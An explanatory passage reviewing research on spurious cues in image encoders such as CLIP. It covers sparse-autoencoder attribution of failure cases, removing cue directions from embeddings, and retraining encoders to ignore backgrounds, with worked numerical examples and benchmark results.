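Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, searched for misleading cues other than backgrounds, without deciding in advance what to look for. They trained sparse autoencoders with 30,000 features, which they call components, on the vector that CLIP's last transformer block produces for the whole image.

A component can be active without affecting the answer, so they estimated each one's contribution to the similarity *y* between an image and a text:

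$$R_j=y-y\big|_{a_j=0}\approx a_j\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial a_j}$$

Here $a_j$ is the activation of component *j*, and the middle expression is the change in similarity when that activation becomes zero. The derivative estimates this change for all components at once.

A component's effect on the similarity score depends on what else is in the image. Suppose an image has 3 units of snow and 4 of bear, so its vector is (3, 4), and the text "polar bear" has the vector (0.28, 0.96). Their cosine similarity is 0.936. Without the snow it would be 0.96, so the snow lowers the score, even though the text vector points slightly towards snow. Comparing only the snow direction with the text would wrongly suggest that the snow raises the score.

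To find unexpected behaviour, Dreyer and colleagues computed the mean contribution of each component for images of a class. They then took images of other things that scored highly for the class name and flagged any component whose contribution was more than three standard deviations above that mean. For example, if a photograph of a construction crane scores highly for the bird called a crane, a component for machinery will contribute far more than it does for photographs of the bird.

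Checking the flagged components of a ViT-B/16 by hand yielded 232 failure cases of four types. Of these, 76 involved words with several meanings, such as "crane", and 78 involved compound nouns, such as "Egyptian cat", where an image may fit only part of the name. Another 57 involved spurious correlations, and 21 involved written words in the image. About two thirds of the cases therefore come from ambiguous class names. Each case is a kind of failure, so these counts do not show how often each one occurs.

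Dreyer and colleagues then compared how well zero-shot classification and linear classifiers trained on the same models' image embeddings could separate true images of a class from the misleading ones. Zero-shot classification was more robust to spurious correlations but much worse with ambiguous class names and words written in the image. More detailed prompts helped zero-shot classification, especially with written words. A linear classifier avoids ambiguous names because it learns from labelled images, but it also learns any cue that correlates with those labels.

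*Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) found a similar drawback of training on labels. It ranks each class's images by how strongly they show spurious features and compares accuracy at the two ends of the ranking. Training a linear classifier on ImageNet lowered CLIP's effective robustness on this test, although the image encoder stayed the same. So even when an embedding records a cue, the classifier determines how much that cue affects the answer.

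Dreyer and colleagues trained a linear classifier to detect melanoma, a skin cancer, from the embeddings of a CLIP model specialised in skin lesions. Two of the most influential components responded to red or pink backgrounds and counted as evidence against melanoma. Adding red to the images lowered accuracy on melanomas from 80.5% to 59.9% and raised it on other lesions from 68.1% to 82.8%. After the team retrained the classifier on embeddings with random amounts of the direction that represents red added, adding red to the images lowered accuracy on melanomas by only 5.1 points.

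### Removing the background from embeddings

Instead of retraining the classifier, one can try to delete the cue from the embedding. If a unit vector *v* points in the cue's direction, the corrected embedding is

$$\bar h=h-(v\cdot h)\,v$$

For example, if *v* is (0, 1) and represents water, removing it changes a bird on water from (0.8, 0.6) to (0.8, 0). This removal works well only if the direction contains no other information that the task needs. Because ducks usually appear on water, a water direction estimated from ordinary photographs may also contain information about ducks.

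*SWORDBENCH* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) measures this side effect as collateral damage, the accuracy lost on images without the cue. The loss depends on how one estimates the direction to remove. For face photographs encoded by DINOv2, removing the direction between the average embeddings of images with and without an attribute lowered this accuracy by 15.3 points. Removing the direction found by a linear support vector machine, a classifier that looks for the widest margin between two groups, lowered it by 0.02 points.

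The direction that best detects a cue is not always the best one to remove. In two tests with text watermarks on SigLIP embeddings, removing the direction found by a support vector machine recovered 61% and 31% of the accuracy lost to the watermark. Removing the direction found by a method that was much worse at detecting the watermark recovered 96% and 85%.

Zaazou and Thomas (2026), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, retrained the image encoder instead of deleting a direction. They started from the idea that a scene's embedding is roughly the sum of its object and background embeddings, the kind of additive structure that Uselis and colleagues studied. They pasted COCO objects onto photographs of places to make 300,000 scenes, then measured the cosine similarity between each scene's embedding and that sum. With ViT-B/16 encoders, the similarity averaged 0.91 for SigLIP 2, 0.82 for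 CLIP, 0.72 for an ImageNet classifier and 0.66 for DINOv2.

These values need a baseline, because image embeddings often lie in a narrow cone. If any two images had a cosine similarity of 0.7, an unrelated image would have a similarity of 0.76 with the sum of two other images' embeddings. Part of the difference between encoders could reflect how narrow their cones are.

The retraining first uses the original encoder to embed each object on many random backgrounds, and the average of these embeddings becomes the object's target. Averaging largely reduces the backgrounds' contributions to a constant shared by all objects. The encoder is then trained to produce the target embedding when the object appears on any new background.

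On Waterbirds, Zaazou and Thomas trained linear classifiers on the resulting embeddings. In the hardest version, every training bird appeared on its usual background, so the background predicted the label perfectly. The table gives accuracy for the worst combination of bird and background, using a CLIP ViT-B/16. The control trained on the same pasted images with class labels instead of target embeddings:

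| Image encoder | 95% of training birds on usual background | 100% on usual background |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 61.6% | 24.5% |
| Control | 82.7% | 71.4% |
| Retrained towards the targets | 92.1% | 91.8% |

Zero-shot accuracy for the worst combination also rose, from 51.3% to 72.1% for CLIP and from 50.9% to 59.1% for SigLIP 2. The method carried over to real photographs. SigLIP 2's worst-group zero-shot accuracy at telling bramblings from bulbuls in CounterAnimal rose from 36.3% to 56.7%. An encoder retrained on vehicles, none of them trucks, also improved at telling cars from trucks.

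These results show that an encoder can discard most background information and still recognise the object, so the two are largely separable. The background need not occupy one fixed direction, though, because retraining can change the encoder in any way that reduces the loss. In a further experiment that supports this caution, Zaazou and Thomas replaced the targets with two random perpendicular vectors, one for waterbirds and one for landbirds. These targets did not depend on any additive structure, yet the encoder still learned to ignore the backgrounds, with 90.2% worst-group accuracy on pasted scenes. On real photographs, worst-group accuracy fell to 11.7%, so targets taken from the original embeddings seem necessary to preserve what CLIP had already learned about the objects.

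The retrained encoder is also worse at recognising scenes. Zaazou and Thomas accept this drawback for tasks such as medical imaging, where the surroundings should not affect the answer, but it makes the encoder less suitable for finding photographs of a particular kind of place.
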